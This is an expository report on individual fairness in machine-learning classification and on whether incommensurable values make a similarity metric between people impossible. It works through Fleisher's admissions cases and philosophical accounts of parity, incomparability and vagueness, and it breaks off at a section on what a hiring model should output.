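# Incommensurability in fair classification: all-pairs distances, partial orders and abstention

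## What is individual fairness, and when are two people incomparable?

Individual fairness requires automated decisions about people, such as those on loans, job interviews and university places, to treat people similarly when they are similar for the task at hand. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) stated this idea mathematically in *Fairness Through Awareness*. Their rule needs a number for every pair of people that measures how different the two are. In *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, Fleisher (2021) objected that no such numbers can exist where the values at stake have no common measure. Räz (2022), in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, then suggested that predictions might take the form of a ranking that leaves some pairs of people unordered, or that a classifier might sometimes withhold its prediction. The dispute draws on the computer science of fair classification and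 the philosophy of value, which use different vocabularies.

### Similar people, similar chances

The idea behind individual fairness is much older than machine learning. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2020) connects it with Aristotle's conception of justice as consistency, which holds that judges should decide like cases alike. The usual alternative is group fairness, which compares statistics across social groups, such as the percentages of men and of women an employer invites to interview. Checking group fairness requires only a record of who belongs to which group, not a measure of how alike any two applicants are.

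Dwork and colleagues defined fairness for individuals because selecting equal shares of each group can still be plainly unfair. A firm that wants to discriminate could interview an equal share of minority applicants but choose unqualified ones, then cite their poor performance as a reason to hire no minority applicants in future.

Their definition starts from a set of people and a set of possible outcomes, in the simplest case two: admit and reject. A classifier M gives each person x a probability for each outcome (Mx for short). Two measures of distance then come in. The similarity metric, d, assigns to every pair of people a number for how different they are with respect to the task. The outcome distance, D, is a number between 0 and 1 for how far apart two people's chances are. The classifier is individually fair if, for every pair x and y,

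D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y).

This is the Lipschitz condition, named after the mathematical term for functions that never stretch distances by more than a fixed factor. For D, Dwork and colleagues suggest the statistical distance, which is half the sum of the gaps between the two people's probabilities of each outcome. With only two outcomes, this is the gap between their chances of admission.

Fleisher illustrates the rule with two college applicants, x and y. They have similar grades and test scores and come from the same high school, but y's family is less wealthy. The metric's designer judged family wealth irrelevant to admission, so the distance between them is very small, d(x, y) = 0.01. The classifier, perhaps because it learned from past decisions that favoured the rich, gives x a 0.9 chance of admission and y only 0.7. Their chances of admission differ by 0.2, as do their chances of rejection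 (0.1 and 0.3), and half the sum of these differences is D = 0.2. This is twenty times the 0.01 that the rule allows, so the classifier breaks the rule.

If x keeps the score of 0.9, y must score between 0.89 and 0.91. But the classifier could also comply by lowering x's score to 0.7. The Lipschitz condition limits only the gap between the two scores, so a college that rejects everyone satisfies it too. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues note in *What's Individual about Individual Fairness?* that the condition also identifies an unfair pair without determining which of the two was treated unfairly. An advantage of the condition is that two people are enough to prove a violation, whereas no fixed, small group of people can prove a breach of equal group shares, since adding or removing others can restore the balance.

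Many classifiers will satisfy the condition for a given metric. Dwork and colleagues leave the choice among them largely to the decision-maker, who assigns a loss to each outcome for each person. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, then finds the classifier with the lowest expected loss that keeps every pair within its limit. The method needs a distance for every pair, and the number of pairs grows fast. A thousand applicants make 499,500 pairs.

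### Conditions on the similarity metric

In mathematics a metric is a measure of distance that meets four conditions:

- Distances are never negative.
- The distance from x to y equals the distance from y to x (symmetry).
- Everyone is at distance zero from themselves, and from nobody else.
- A detour is never shorter than the direct route: d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z). This is the triangle inequality.

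In a metric, only identical points are at distance zero, but individual fairness drops this requirement. Two applicants who differ only in family wealth, for instance, may be at distance zero, and the classifier must then give them identical chances. Räz notes that this makes d, strictly speaking, a pseudo-metric. Dwork and colleagues state in a footnote that they need only non-negativity, symmetry and zero distance to oneself, but Fleisher observes that they use the triangle inequality in their proofs and that most later researchers assume it. Dropping it makes less difference than one might expect, because the statistical distance obeys the triangle inequality even if d does not. If x and y are 0.01 apart and y and z are 0.02 apart, the chances of x and z can differ by at most 0.03, even if d(x, z) is 0.5.

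The rule requires nothing until someone supplies the distances, which Räz illustrates with two extremes. If everyone is at distance zero from everyone else, the classifier must treat all people identically. If every two people are at distance one, any classifier passes, since D never exceeds one.

Dwork and colleagues hoped for a metric that captures how similar people truly are for the task or, failing that, society's best approximation. They wanted the metric to be public and open to revision, and imagined that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation propose it. Fifteen years later, the lack of such a metric is still the main obstacle to using individual fairness. Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, report that individual fairness has been less common than group fairness in applied work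 because suitable measures of similarity are hard to specify. Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, find the same difficulty even in personalised medicine, where group-level adjustments would defeat the purpose. For a system that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays, the metric would have to measure how similar two X-rays are in their signs of pneumonia.

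### Rankings with gaps

If x is 0.01 from y, then y is 0.01 from x, so a distance doesn't show which of two people is ahead. A ranking does, but it doesn't show by how much.

A total order ranks every pair of items, one above the other, as house numbers do along one side of a street. A partial order can leave some pairs unranked, but the rankings it does make must be consistent. If a is above b and b is above c, then a is above c, and nothing is above itself. Descent in a family is a partial order. A grandmother ranks above her daughter and granddaughter, but two sisters are unranked because neither descends from the other.

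Being unranked is different from being tied. If two runners tie, anyone who beat one also beat the other, but unranked pairs don't work this way. In a family tree ordered by descent, a mother and an aunt are unranked, and so are the aunt and the mother's daughter, yet the mother ranks above her daughter. Scores can't represent this if equal scores stand for "unranked", because the mother and daughter would both need the same score as the aunt, which would make them equal to each other.

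### Incommensurable values, incomparable items

Some gaps in a ranking come from missing information. Philosophers have argued that others come from the values by which people rank things.

Two values are incommensurable if they have no common measure by which an amount of one can be exchanged for an amount of the other. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, traces the idea to the Pythagoreans, who discovered that no ratio of whole numbers gives the length of the diagonal of a square with sides of length one. Aristotle extended it to values so different that a single unit, such as money, might not measure both. Such values lack a shared cardinal scale, which is a scale with units, such as inches. In Chang's example, nobody can say that the fairness of progressive taxation is worth three times the pleasure of a slice of blueberry pie.

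The claim that values are incommensurable has a weak version, that no single unit measures all values, and a strong version, that no unit measures even two of them. The difference matters for classification because a college needs a unit only for the few values it cares about in admissions, and the weak version leaves open that it might find one.

Two things can be compared even without a common unit of measurement. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* points out, a person can be sure that oatmeal is a better breakfast than cereal without being able to say how much better. Chang therefore reserves the word "incomparable" for two items with no positive comparative relation between them, meaning that neither is better, they are not equally good, and no other relation of that kind holds. "Not better than" is not a positive relation, because an item that is not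 better than another may be worse or equally good.

Two items are comparable or incomparable only in some respect. Two paintings may be incomparable in beauty but easy to compare by market price. When the respect does not apply to the items, as tastiness does not apply to the number four or the colour blue, philosophers call them noncomparable rather than incomparable. Calling two applicants incomparable is likewise a claim about them as candidates for a particular task, and they may still be comparable in height or test scores.

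According to the trichotomy thesis, there are exactly three comparative relations: of any two comparable items, the first is better than the second, worse, or exactly as good. Length works this way, because if neither of two pieces of string is longer, they are the same length. Fleisher applies the thesis to taste. If it is true, someone who knows the taste of both chocolate and prunes, can compare them and prefers neither must find them equally good. Real numbers follow the same pattern, since for any two of them exactly one of <, = and > holds. A scheme that measures the value of each option by a real number therefore has the trichotomy thesis built in.

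Hard choices challenge the thesis because many of them show insensitivity to sweetening, where a small improvement to one option does not settle the choice. Fleisher describes Adele, who has just finished her doctorate and cannot decide between working for a charity and becoming an assistant professor. A friend offers her twenty dollars if she takes the professorship. She prefers the professorship with the twenty dollars to the professorship without it, but she reasonably remains undecided between the two jobs. If the jobs had been exactly equal in value, the twenty dollars would have settled the choice. So they were not equal, and neither seemed better to begin with.

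In general, suppose that A is neither better nor worse than B, and that A+, a slightly improved version of A, is still not better than B. Then A and B cannot be equally good, because if they were, A+ would be better than B. So none of the three relations holds between A and B. Fleisher concludes that either the options are incomparable or the trichotomy thesis is false, while other philosophers attribute such cases to vagueness or ignorance. Chang proposes a fourth relation, parity, which would make the options comparable.

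### Two words and their several uses

Authors disagree on how to use "incommensurable" and "incomparable". The philosopher Joseph Raz used them interchangeably. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Incommensurable Values*, Andersson and Hsieh (2021) applied "incommensurable" to values such as liberty and equality, and "incomparable" to options such as studying law or studying philosophy. The entry's 2025 revision applies both words to items. Two items are incommensurable if neither is better and they are not equally good, and incomparable only if no positive relation holds between them. Two careers on a par would then be incommensurable but comparable. Some fairness researchers also write "comparable" where they mean "similar".

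From here on, this report follows Chang and Fleisher in using "incommensurable" for values and "incomparable" for the things that have value, including people considered as candidates. Two people are "unranked" when a partial order neither places one above the other nor places them level, whatever the reason. They may be incomparable or on a par, or there may be too little evidence to place them.

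### A number for every pair

A similarity metric assigns a distance to every pair of individuals, and Räz locates the problem of incommensurability in this requirement. The distances are real numbers, so any two of them can also be compared. For example, a college might value both scientific promise and service to the community. Its metric must contain a distance between a young scientist with several prizes and a devoted volunteer, and that distance must be larger than, smaller than or equal to the distance between two scientists of unequal talent. By choosing these distances, the college commits itself to a view of how much a difference in kind matters relative to a difference in degree.

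Methods for learning a metric from human judgement make the same assumption. Olson and colleagues asked experts questions such as "is person i more similar to j or to k?", which people find easier than estimating a distance. Their model allows for mistakes but records only one of two answers, so an expert who can make neither comparison has no way to say so. An algorithm uses the answers to estimate a formula that turns the recorded features of any two people into a distance, including pairs that no expert considered. With enough people and answers, the estimate approaches the metric behind the experts' judgements, if one exists. Fleisher objects that many tasks have no such metric.

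## How does Fleisher argue that no similarity metric can exist?

Fleisher argues that for many tasks there is no similarity metric to find, and that any set of distances would misstate the values at stake, however much data and expert advice went into it. Researchers who work on individual fairness usually treat the metric as something they have yet to find. Olson and colleagues, for instance, call the step from everyday notions of similarity to a formal distance an ill-posed mathematical question without more context, which they get from experts.

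The argument that no similarity metric can exist is the last of four objections in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*. The first three are that a system can treat similar people similarly and still be unfair to all of them, that researchers who learn a metric from human judges risk copying the judges' biases, and that nobody can say which people are similar without first deciding what is fair.

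The argument from incommensurability builds on this need for prior moral judgements. It has four premises:

1. A fair metric rests on moral judgements about which differences between people count for the task, and how much.
2. Those judgements must track the values that matter for the task.
3. For many tasks, some of those values are incommensurable.
4. No function that assigns a real number to each pair of people can combine incommensurable values accurately.

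It follows that for such tasks no accurate similarity metric exists.

### Moral judgements behind the distances

Fleisher uses two imaginary universities to show why a metric needs moral judgement. Each has a system that learned from past admissions decisions and takes race into account when identifying students likely to succeed. At one university, the past decisions favoured white applicants, and the system copies that preference. Its predictions are accurate because racism at the university and in the job market holds Black students back. The other university practises affirmative action. It adds points to Black applicants' scores on the SAT, a standard American admissions test, because the test may be biased and Black applicants typically have less access to preparation. Its metric should therefore place a white applicant who scored 1400 close to a Black applicant who scored 1250.

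For either university, someone could write down a metric under which its system passes the Lipschitz condition. Only a moral judgement about how race may count separates the fair metric from the unfair one, and that judgement must be accurate, meaning it tracks the values in question. Requiring accuracy doesn't presuppose objective moral facts. Expressivists, who hold that moral judgements express attitudes instead of describing facts, also allow that a judgement can be inaccurate, for example when it doesn't express the speaker's actual attitudes. Even if the values are only a person's preferences, they can still lack a common measure.

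A defender of individual fairness can accept all this and reply that the metric is still useful for combining a college's moral judgements once the college has made them. The Lipschitz condition could then identify the pairs that a classifier treats unfairly. Fleisher calls this reply promising but points out that it works only where the judgements fit together into a coherent metric, and incommensurable values are the reason to think that they often don't.

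### Adele and the twenty dollars

The evidence for incommensurable values comes from hard choices. Adele is torn between working at a charity and taking an assistant professorship, and she remains torn even when the professorship comes with an extra twenty dollars. She has moral reasons for both, since she would relieve people's suffering and show solidarity with them at the charity, and do research and teach as a professor.

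Traditional decision theory describes a person's preferences with a utility function, which gives every option a real number, with higher numbers for better options. Suppose the professorship gets 50 and the professorship with twenty dollars gets 50.1. If the charity job's number is below 50.1, Adele should prefer the professorship with the money. If it is 50.1 or higher, it is also above 50, so she should prefer the charity job to the professorship without the money. She has neither preference, so no utility function describes her preferences.

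The underlying reason is that numbers obey negative transitivity, a condition on any three options. If a person does not prefer the first to the second, and does not prefer the second to the third, then the person must not prefer the first to the third. Numbers always comply: if a is not greater than b, and b is not greater than c, then a cannot be greater than c. Adele's preferences do not comply:

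- She does not prefer the professorship with twenty dollars to the charity.
- She does not prefer the charity to the professorship without the money.
- She does prefer the professorship with twenty dollars to the professorship without it.

Equivalently, negative transitivity requires that if a person prefers one option to another, every third option is worse than the better one, better than the worse one, or both. Adele's preferences violate this condition because she prefers the sweetened professorship to the plain one, but the charity job is neither worse than the sweetened professorship nor better than the plain one.

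Ordinary transitivity is a different condition. It requires someone who prefers a to b, and b to c, to prefer a to c. Adele meets it because she has only one preference among her three options. Her preferences form a partial order in which the charity is unranked against both versions of the professorship, just as an aunt in a family tree is neither an ancestor nor a descendant of her sister or her sister's daughter. Adele's one preference conflicts with nothing, so anyone who calls her irrational must object that she has too few preferences.

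### Bridget and Claire

The admissions example has the same structure. A university committee must choose between Bridget and Claire, who both have a grade average of 3.8 and an SAT score of 1300. Bridget has a history of volunteering for charity, and Claire has won several student science competitions. The committee wants to promote student success, intellectual achievement, a nurturing community and diversity, among other values. It finds the choice hard and ends its first meeting undecided. At the next meeting, it learns that Claire has retaken the SAT and scored 1320.

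According to Fleisher, the committee may reasonably remain undecided. If it does, Bridget and Claire cannot originally have been equally good candidates, because if they had been, the twenty extra points would have put Claire ahead. The committee's preferences also violate negative transitivity, because it prefers the improved Claire to the original Claire but does not prefer the improved Claire to Bridget, or Bridget to the original Claire.

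The case needs an improvement that makes Claire a better candidate without settling the choice between her and Bridget. If the committee thought that twenty SAT points meant nothing, Claire would be no better than before, and all three candidates could have the same score. If it thought the points decisive, a scale would also work, with Bridget level with the original Claire and the improved Claire above them both. Fleisher says that a reader who finds Adele irrational will probably find some other hard choice reasonable. A reader who objects to the figure of twenty points can likewise pick another improvement, so the argument fails only if every improvement would either make no difference or settle the choice.

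If the committee's values had a common measure, the committee could work out how much each candidate would contribute to each value, convert the contributions into a common unit and add them up. Each candidate's total would be a number, so preferences based on the totals would obey negative transitivity. The committee's preferences violate negative transitivity, so at least some of its values lack a common measure. On a conference poster, Fleisher names two such values, charity work and supporting women scientists.

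This conclusion is compatible with several accounts of hard choices. Bridget and Claire may be incomparable, or they may be on a par, as Chang would say. John Broome holds that "comparable" is a vague concept, so in such cases it is indeterminate whether the options compare. Fleisher argues that any of these would make the values incommensurable. He does not list ignorance as a possibility, although he describes the committee as "unsure which applicant would be better". If one applicant is better and the committee just hasn't worked out which, its values may have a common measure.

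### Three distances that contradict each other

Up to this point the cases concern which candidate is better, whereas a similarity metric records how different two people are. To connect the two, Fleisher introduces another applicant, Alice, and supposes that she is the ideal student. A candidate's distance from Alice is then a distance from the ideal. (The argument does not need Alice to be ideal, but it is easier to state that way.) Let A stand for Alice, B for Bridget, C for Claire with her first score and C+ for Claire with her second. A metric that respects the committee's judgements would have to meet three conditions:

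- The committee cannot decide between Bridget and Claire, so they are equally far from Alice: d(A, B) = d(A, C).
- It still cannot decide after Claire's new score, so Bridget and the improved Claire are also equally far from Alice: d(A, B) = d(A, C+).
- The improved Claire is a better candidate than Claire was, so she is nearer to Alice: d(A, C+) < d(A, C).

Call Bridget's distance from Alice x, Claire's y and the improved Claire's z. The conditions are then x = y, x = z and z < y, which combine into

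x = z < y = x.

This would make x smaller than itself. For example, if Claire starts at a distance of 0.30, then Bridget must be at 0.30, and so must the improved Claire, but the improved Claire must also be nearer than 0.30.

The crucial inference in Fleisher's poster is that Bridget and Claire are "on a par, so equally far" from Alice. This inference is open to challenge because the committee compared the two candidates with each other but never compared either with Alice.

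Another way out of the contradiction looks less promising, which is to object that Claire before and after the second test is one person, so no pool of applicants ever contains both. A metric works from people's recorded features, and two different applicants could have the same records as Claire before and after the test. A formula of the kind that Olson and colleagues estimate would give each of them a distance from Alice.

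Weakening the definition of a metric does not avoid the objection either. The derivation uses neither symmetry nor the triangle inequality, only that distances are real numbers and that no real number is smaller than itself. Fleisher therefore extends the objection to similarity functions that are not metrics, such as the one in a 2020 method by Bechavod, Jung and Wu. That method learns from human auditors and requires only that the function return a real number.

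### What remains of individual fairness

The argument applies only to tasks in which incommensurable values bear on who is similar to whom. Fleisher believes that there are many such tasks but works through only college admissions, so how widely the objection applies depends on how often other decisions about people resemble an admissions committee's. The argument does not rule out a metric for a system that looks for signs of pneumonia in X-rays, because that task involves a single question.

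The contradiction also doesn't show how inaccurate the best available metric would be, and Dwork and colleagues were willing to settle for an approximation. Suppose twenty SAT points bring Claire 0.001 closer to Alice. A metric that placed Bridget halfway between the two Claires would miss each required equality by only 0.0005. The error grows with the size of the improvement that leaves the committee undecided. If Claire could gain 150 points, move 0.1 closer to Alice and still not be preferred to Bridget, the best compromise would be off by 0.05, which is five times the distance between Fleisher's two applicants who differ in family wealth. The twenty-point case is enough to prove that no metric is exactly right, but to show that every metric is badly wrong, Fleisher would need cases where large improvements also leave the committee undecided.

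For tasks without incommensurable values, Fleisher keeps individual fairness as one tool among several. It is evidence of unfairness if a system clearly treats similar people differently. Satisfying the Lipschitz condition is evidence of fairness, but other findings can override it, such as an unexpected breach of a group fairness rule. Like Binns, Fleisher thinks using individual and group rules together should be standard practice.

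According to Fleisher, nobody in the individual fairness literature had explicitly considered incommensurability. Fleisher mentions two possible responses, alternative decision theories and partial-order rankings, and raises difficulties for both.

### Does group fairness have the same problem?

Fleisher argues that it is not obvious how his objection to individual fairness, which rests on incommensurable values, would carry over to group fairness. A group rule compares statistics, such as the error rates of a risk score for black and for white defendants. To apply it, an auditor has to assign people to groups correctly, which is hard when categories such as race are socially constructed and people belong to several groups at once. But the auditor does not have to judge how similar two people are. Fleisher adds that the model under audit may well involve a metric, but that this metric need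 not be sensitive to incommensurable moral values.

Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, gives a related defence of a group rule called base rate tracking, which requires the average risk scores of two groups to differ by as much as their base rates do. A group's base rate is the percentage of its members who have the trait the system predicts. If a system predicts who will like the next James Bond film, two groups are similar to the extent that similar percentages of them will like it. Eva argues that groups have a statistical structure that supports such comparisons and that individuals do not. Comparing two percentages also doesn't require trading one value off against another, so a case like Bridget and Claire's cannot arise between groups.

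However, this works only after someone has chosen the trait, and the same is true of the error rates in Fleisher's own example. Fleisher's later paper, *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, defines the false positive rate as the number of people a system wrongly flags divided by the number of people who lack the trait. An auditor therefore needs to know each person's true outcome as well as their group. Arrest records give an imperfect answer for defendants, but no record shows whether admitting Bridget instead of Claire was an error. The college could make graduation its target, which would allow an audit of error rates, but it would then have set its other values aside or decided that graduation represents them all. Only rules that ignore true outcomes, such as equal admission rates, avoid this choice.

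A bigger gap in Fleisher's answer concerns the model that the auditor is checking. As Räz notes, a predictor that assigns scores to people also puts them in order. Suppose that a model gives Claire 0.70 before her second test and 0.71 after it. Bridget's score must be below 0.71 or above 0.70. The model therefore places her behind Claire after the second test or ahead of Claire before it (or both), but the committee judged that she was neither. This happens whether the auditor applies equal error rates, equal admission rates or the Lipschitz condition.

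A fairness rule can change how scores rank people, but the scores still rank them. The Lipschitz condition even allows the order to be reversed. Räz considers a model that reflects every score about the admission threshold, so that with a threshold of 0.5, a score of 0.7 becomes 0.3. This swaps the people above the threshold with those below it. The gap between any two scores stays the same, so if the original model satisfied the condition, the reversed one does too.

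Fleisher's answer therefore works for the rule but not for the model. Incommensurable values are a problem for individual fairness in both the metric and the scores, but for a rule such as equal admission rates they are a problem only in the scores. Räz summarises Fleisher's objection as a worry about whether predictions are commensurable, although Fleisher's derivation concerns distances between people. On Räz's reading, the objection applies to any model that scores people on a task involving incommensurable values.

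Fleisher could reply that many models predict something narrower than overall merit. A model that estimates each applicant's chance of graduating compares Bridget and Claire only in that respect, and they may well be comparable there. This is a good defence of the prediction, but it doesn't cover a college that admits people in order of their scores, because the college then treats a ranking by one value as a ranking by all of them.

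Several philosophers have made broader claims about AI and hard choices. In a 2021 New Statesman column, Chang objected that AI allows only for one option being better or the two being equally good, in which case one can flip a coin. Scoring models fit this description, since two scores are either unequal or tied. A conference poster, *Hard Choices and Hard Limits in Artificial Intelligence*, goes further, arguing that machine learning requires a utility function (also called a reward or objective function) and that hard choices therefore limit what AI can decide. But an objective function need not rank applicants. As Fleisher explains, training a classifier typically means minimising a measure of its errors, and such a measure compares versions of the model. The applicants' order comes from the scores the finished model gives them.

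Giving each applicant four separate scores, one for achievement, another for community and so on, only postpones the problem of finding a single order, since the college must eventually get from four scores to one decision. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that AI agents that pursue several objectives through multi-objective optimisation are unable to identify incommensurability because of their design. Wang's subject is agents that choose between options, not classifiers that score people.

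### Fleisher's later work

*Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, forthcoming in the philosophy journal *Ergo*, does not return to incommensurability. Fleisher focuses on group fairness and sets individual fairness aside in a footnote, which refers readers to the 2021 paper for the problems with individual fairness. The new paper develops an idea from the end of the 2021 paper. Fleisher argues that no statistical criterion is necessary or sufficient for fairness, and that satisfying or violating a criterion is evidence whose weight depends on the circumstances.

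The footnote adds that this account can easily accommodate individual fairness. In 2021 Fleisher endorsed such evidence only where the values at stake are commensurable, and the footnote does not repeat that restriction. Whether the restriction is needed matters in practice. Bridget and Claire are enough to refute a metric that defines fairness, because it has to be right about every pair, but one that only supplies evidence could be wrong about them and still flag a classifier that gives chances of 0.9 and 0.7 to applicants who differ in little but family wealth. Fleisher does not discuss this possibility in either paper.

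## Are some people impossible to rank, or only hard to rank?

A hiring committee may fail to rank two candidates because it knows too little about them, or because no ranking exists. Fleisher's case of Bridget and Claire counts against a common measure only if the committee's difficulty isn't just a lack of knowledge. Philosophers have offered several accounts of such comparisons, and what a model that scores applicants should output depends on which account is right.

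In *Computing Apples and Oranges?*, Sahlgren and Laitinen apply three of these accounts to a hiring example. A technology company wants to hire an ethicist, and three candidates stand out. Alex and Bill are academic philosophers with well-cited publications on the ethics of technology. Connie is a computer scientist who has worked on ethical development at leading companies. The recruiters use a machine learning system to rank the three, and it places Alex slightly above Bill, perhaps because Alex has published one more paper. The recruiters then wonder whether any system could rank Alex against Connie.

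As in Fleisher's cases, a small difference does not settle the choice. Bill is slightly worse than Alex but does not seem worse than Connie. Alex+ (Alex with one extra publication) is better than Alex but does not seem better than Connie.

### A true ranking that nobody knows

The philosopher Donald Regan held that the trichotomy thesis is true of any two items. On his view, Alex is better than Connie, worse than Connie or exactly as good, and if it seems otherwise, that is only because human knowledge is limited. In his best argument, he asks how anyone can be sure that neither candidate is better. Very different items are hard to compare, so perhaps the recruiters can only conclude that they are uncertain. Ignorance would also explain why small improvements don't settle the comparison. If the recruiters have no idea whether Connie is far ahead of Alex or far behind, they will still have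 no idea after one more paper.

Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, answers with cases where ignorance doesn't seem to be involved. A person tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of tea and finds neither tastes better. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea, but still not better than the coffee. Regan would have to say that one drink does taste better to this person, or that the two taste equally good, and that the person cannot find out which.

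Regan's defenders could concede matters of taste and keep the claim for careers and candidates, where nobody has the same authority. Chang imagines a philosophy department that must decide which of two applicants has shown more talent in their writings. Its members study everything, consult opinion around the world and conclude that neither has shown more. Chang argues that they have positive evidence for this conclusion, and that Regan must explain why careful people would so regularly get it wrong.

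This reply is weaker for Alex and Connie. Chang's department agreed to judge only past work because future merit is hard to predict. The company, however, wants someone who will do the job well, so it lacks many of the relevant facts. But as Sahlgren and Laitinen point out, decision-makers partly set the terms of a choice themselves, and learning more about Connie would not settle how much a publication should count.

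### Nothing comparative holds

Joseph Raz held that in a hard comparison, such as the one between Alex and Connie, it is false that either candidate is better and false that they are equally good (Constantinescu 2011, *Value Incomparability and Indeterminacy*). The judgements about small improvements support this view and, together with the trichotomy thesis, imply that the two candidates are incomparable.

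Sahlgren and Laitinen's example of Don, a philosopher who is clearly worse than Alex and Bill in every respect, poses a problem for this account. Connie is plausibly better than Don, so a philosopher and a computer scientist are not incomparable just because their merits differ in kind. Raz can accept this, since a partial order can place Don below Connie and leave Alex unranked against her. But if we imagine a series of gradually better philosophers from Don to Alex, at some point they would have to stop being comparable with Connie.

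### Parity and the chaining argument

Chang argues that they never stop. Her chaining argument, applied to the three candidates, goes as follows:

1. Alex is neither better nor worse than Connie, and they are not equally good, because a small improvement to Alex would not settle the matter.
2. Connie is better than Don, so those two are comparable.
3. A series of imaginary philosophers leads from Don up to Alex, each differing from the one before by a small change in a single respect, such as one more paper.
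4. Between candidates as different as a philosopher and a computer scientist, such a small change cannot turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one.
5. Connie is therefore comparable with the second philosopher in the series, then with the third, and so on up to Alex.
6. Alex and Connie are comparable, but none of the three standard relations holds between them, so a fourth must. Chang calls it parity.

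The argument relies on step 4, not on comparability being transitive. Chang restricts step 4 to comparisons that weigh one merit against another. Suppose the recruiters refuse to weigh merits. They score research and industry experience out of ten, and rank one candidate above another only if the first is at least as good in both and better in one. Connie has 5 for research and 7 for industry. A philosopher with 5 and 5 is worse than Connie under this rule, but the tiny change of raising the philosopher's research score to 5.1 makes the two incomparable. Chang accepts that incomparability is possible in such cases.

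She also concedes that many small changes may add up to a new kind of value. If a lawyer's salary rises step by step from $82,000 to $515,600, at some point the career also puts the lawyer in the upper class, and comparisons made before that point may not apply after it. The argument still works if at least one series has no such jump.

A more serious worry is that step 4 resembles a step in the ancient paradox of the heap. In that paradox, removing one grain of sand never turns a heap into something else, so a single grain must be a heap. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that the chaining argument similarly exploits the vagueness of "is comparable with". Chang replies that comparability, unlike baldness, does not seem to come in degrees, although she is not sure that this settles the question. If Elson is right, there is no exact point in the series where comparability with Connie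 ends, but Alex may still be incomparable with her.

Unlike equality, parity is not transitive. Alex and Alex+ are each on a par with Connie but not with each other, because Alex+ is better. Hsieh (2007), in *Is incomparability a problem for anyone?*, notes that many would find a fourth relation unacceptable because "at least as good as" would no longer be transitive either. If that phrase covers parity, Alex is at least as good as Connie and Connie is at least as good as Alex+, but Alex is not at least as good as Alex+.

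### Indeterminate comparisons

Broome (1997), in *Is incommensurability vagueness?*, also compares one fixed item with a continuous series of others. If Connie is the fixed item, the series could be philosophers with less and less research. Those at the top are better than Connie and those at the bottom are worse. Broome asks what is true in the zone between them, where the comparison has no clear answer.

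It may be false that these philosophers are better than Connie and also false that she is better than them. Broome calls this hard indeterminacy, and both Raz's account and Chang's imply it. The other possibility, soft indeterminacy, is that each claim is neither true nor false, just as it may be neither true nor false that a man with thinning hair is bald.

Broome argues for soft indeterminacy from what he calls the collapsing principle: if it is false that y is better than x, but not false that x is better than y, then x is better than y. He imagines naming a suburb of Canberra after the greatest Australian who does not yet have one, with Exe and Wye as the candidates. Suppose the claim that Wye is the greater of the two is false, while the same claim about Exe is not. The suburb should then obviously go to Exe. Broome thinks this would be obvious only if Exe were greater.

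This principle rules out a hard zone with blurred edges. For every philosopher near the top of the zone, it is false that Connie is better. If it were vague whether one of them was better than Connie, the principle would make that philosopher better. The edge must therefore be sharp, so that some tiny addition to a philosopher's research would change "better than Connie" from false to true. Broome cannot believe that there is such a boundary, since nobody could detect it.

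However, the principle also gives a soft zone a sharp edge, between philosophers for whom "better than Connie" is true and those for whom it is not. Broome admits that this is paradoxical and calls soft indeterminacy the lesser of two evils. Carlson (2004), in *Broome's argument against value incomparability*, finds the principle dubious. The idea that hard comparisons are vague may not depend on the principle, since Elson defends the idea without it in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*.

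The vagueness may come from the weights. Suppose Alex scores 7 for research and 5 for industry, while Connie again has 5 and 7. The recruiters believe that research should count for between 40 and 60 per cent of the total but have no more exact view. At 40 per cent, Connie leads by 6.2 to 5.8, and at 60 per cent Alex leads by the same margin. Raising Alex's research score to 7.2 puts Alex+ ahead of Alex under every weighting in this range, but still behind Connie at 40 per cent. A philosopher with 5 for industry would need a research score above 8 to beat Connie under every weighting in the range.

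According to supervaluation theory, which Broome describes as the most widely held theory of vagueness, a vague statement is true if it is true under every acceptable way of making it precise. Under each weighting, one of the three standard relations holds between Alex and Connie, but it is not always the same one. So it is true that one of the three holds, but not true of any particular one that it does. Broome can therefore agree with Regan that there are only three relations without supposing that a hidden fact determines which one holds.

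Broome also argues against the view that one person's good can never be weighed against another's. He says a piece of luck would clearly do more good for someone in grinding poverty than for someone who already has plenty. The recruiters' rule against weighing different goods has a similar problem. It leaves Connie unranked against a philosopher with 10 for research and 6.9 for industry, even though almost anyone would hire the philosopher first. Once the recruiters admit that some trade-offs are clear, they should expect others to be borderline.

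### Coarse bands

Hsieh (2005), in *Equality, Clumpiness and Incomparability*, argues against a fourth relation because values can be "clumpy", sorting things into bands. With school grades, for example, two essays may differ in many ways and both deserve exactly the top grade. Sahlgren and Laitinen explain that the number of bands depends on how finely one compares. The recruiters might start with "top-notch" and "unsuitable", then add "moderately suitable" between them. If Alex, Bill and Connie are all top-notch, they are exactly equal as candidates, even though their publications and experience differ.

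This keeps both the trichotomy thesis and transitivity, but it means giving up a judgement that looked secure, that Alex+ is a better candidate than Alex, if the two are in the same band. Bands also separate candidates who fall just either side of an edge. In Sahlgren and Laitinen's example, the model scores Alex at 0.9 and Bill at 0.89. If the top band started at 0.9, a difference of one paper would put Alex and Bill in different bands, while candidates at 0.9 and 0.99 would count as equal.

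Peterson (2007), in *Parity, Clumpiness and Rational Choice*, argues that people who accept parity or clumpy values, together with a few plausible premises, can lose money through a series of trades. An employer who has hired Alex+ might agree to swap Alex+ for Connie, and then Connie for Alex, since neither swap is for someone worse. The employer would then pay a little to get Alex+ back, and the cycle could repeat. The last step is harder to apply to Hsieh's view, because an employer who thinks Alex and Alex+ are exactly equal has no reason to pay.

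### What should the hiring model output?

If Regan is right, an ideal model would rank everyone, with Alex at 0.9 above Bill at 0.89 and Connie somewhere on the same scale. Any gap in the ranking would come only from missing information, and better evidence could close it.

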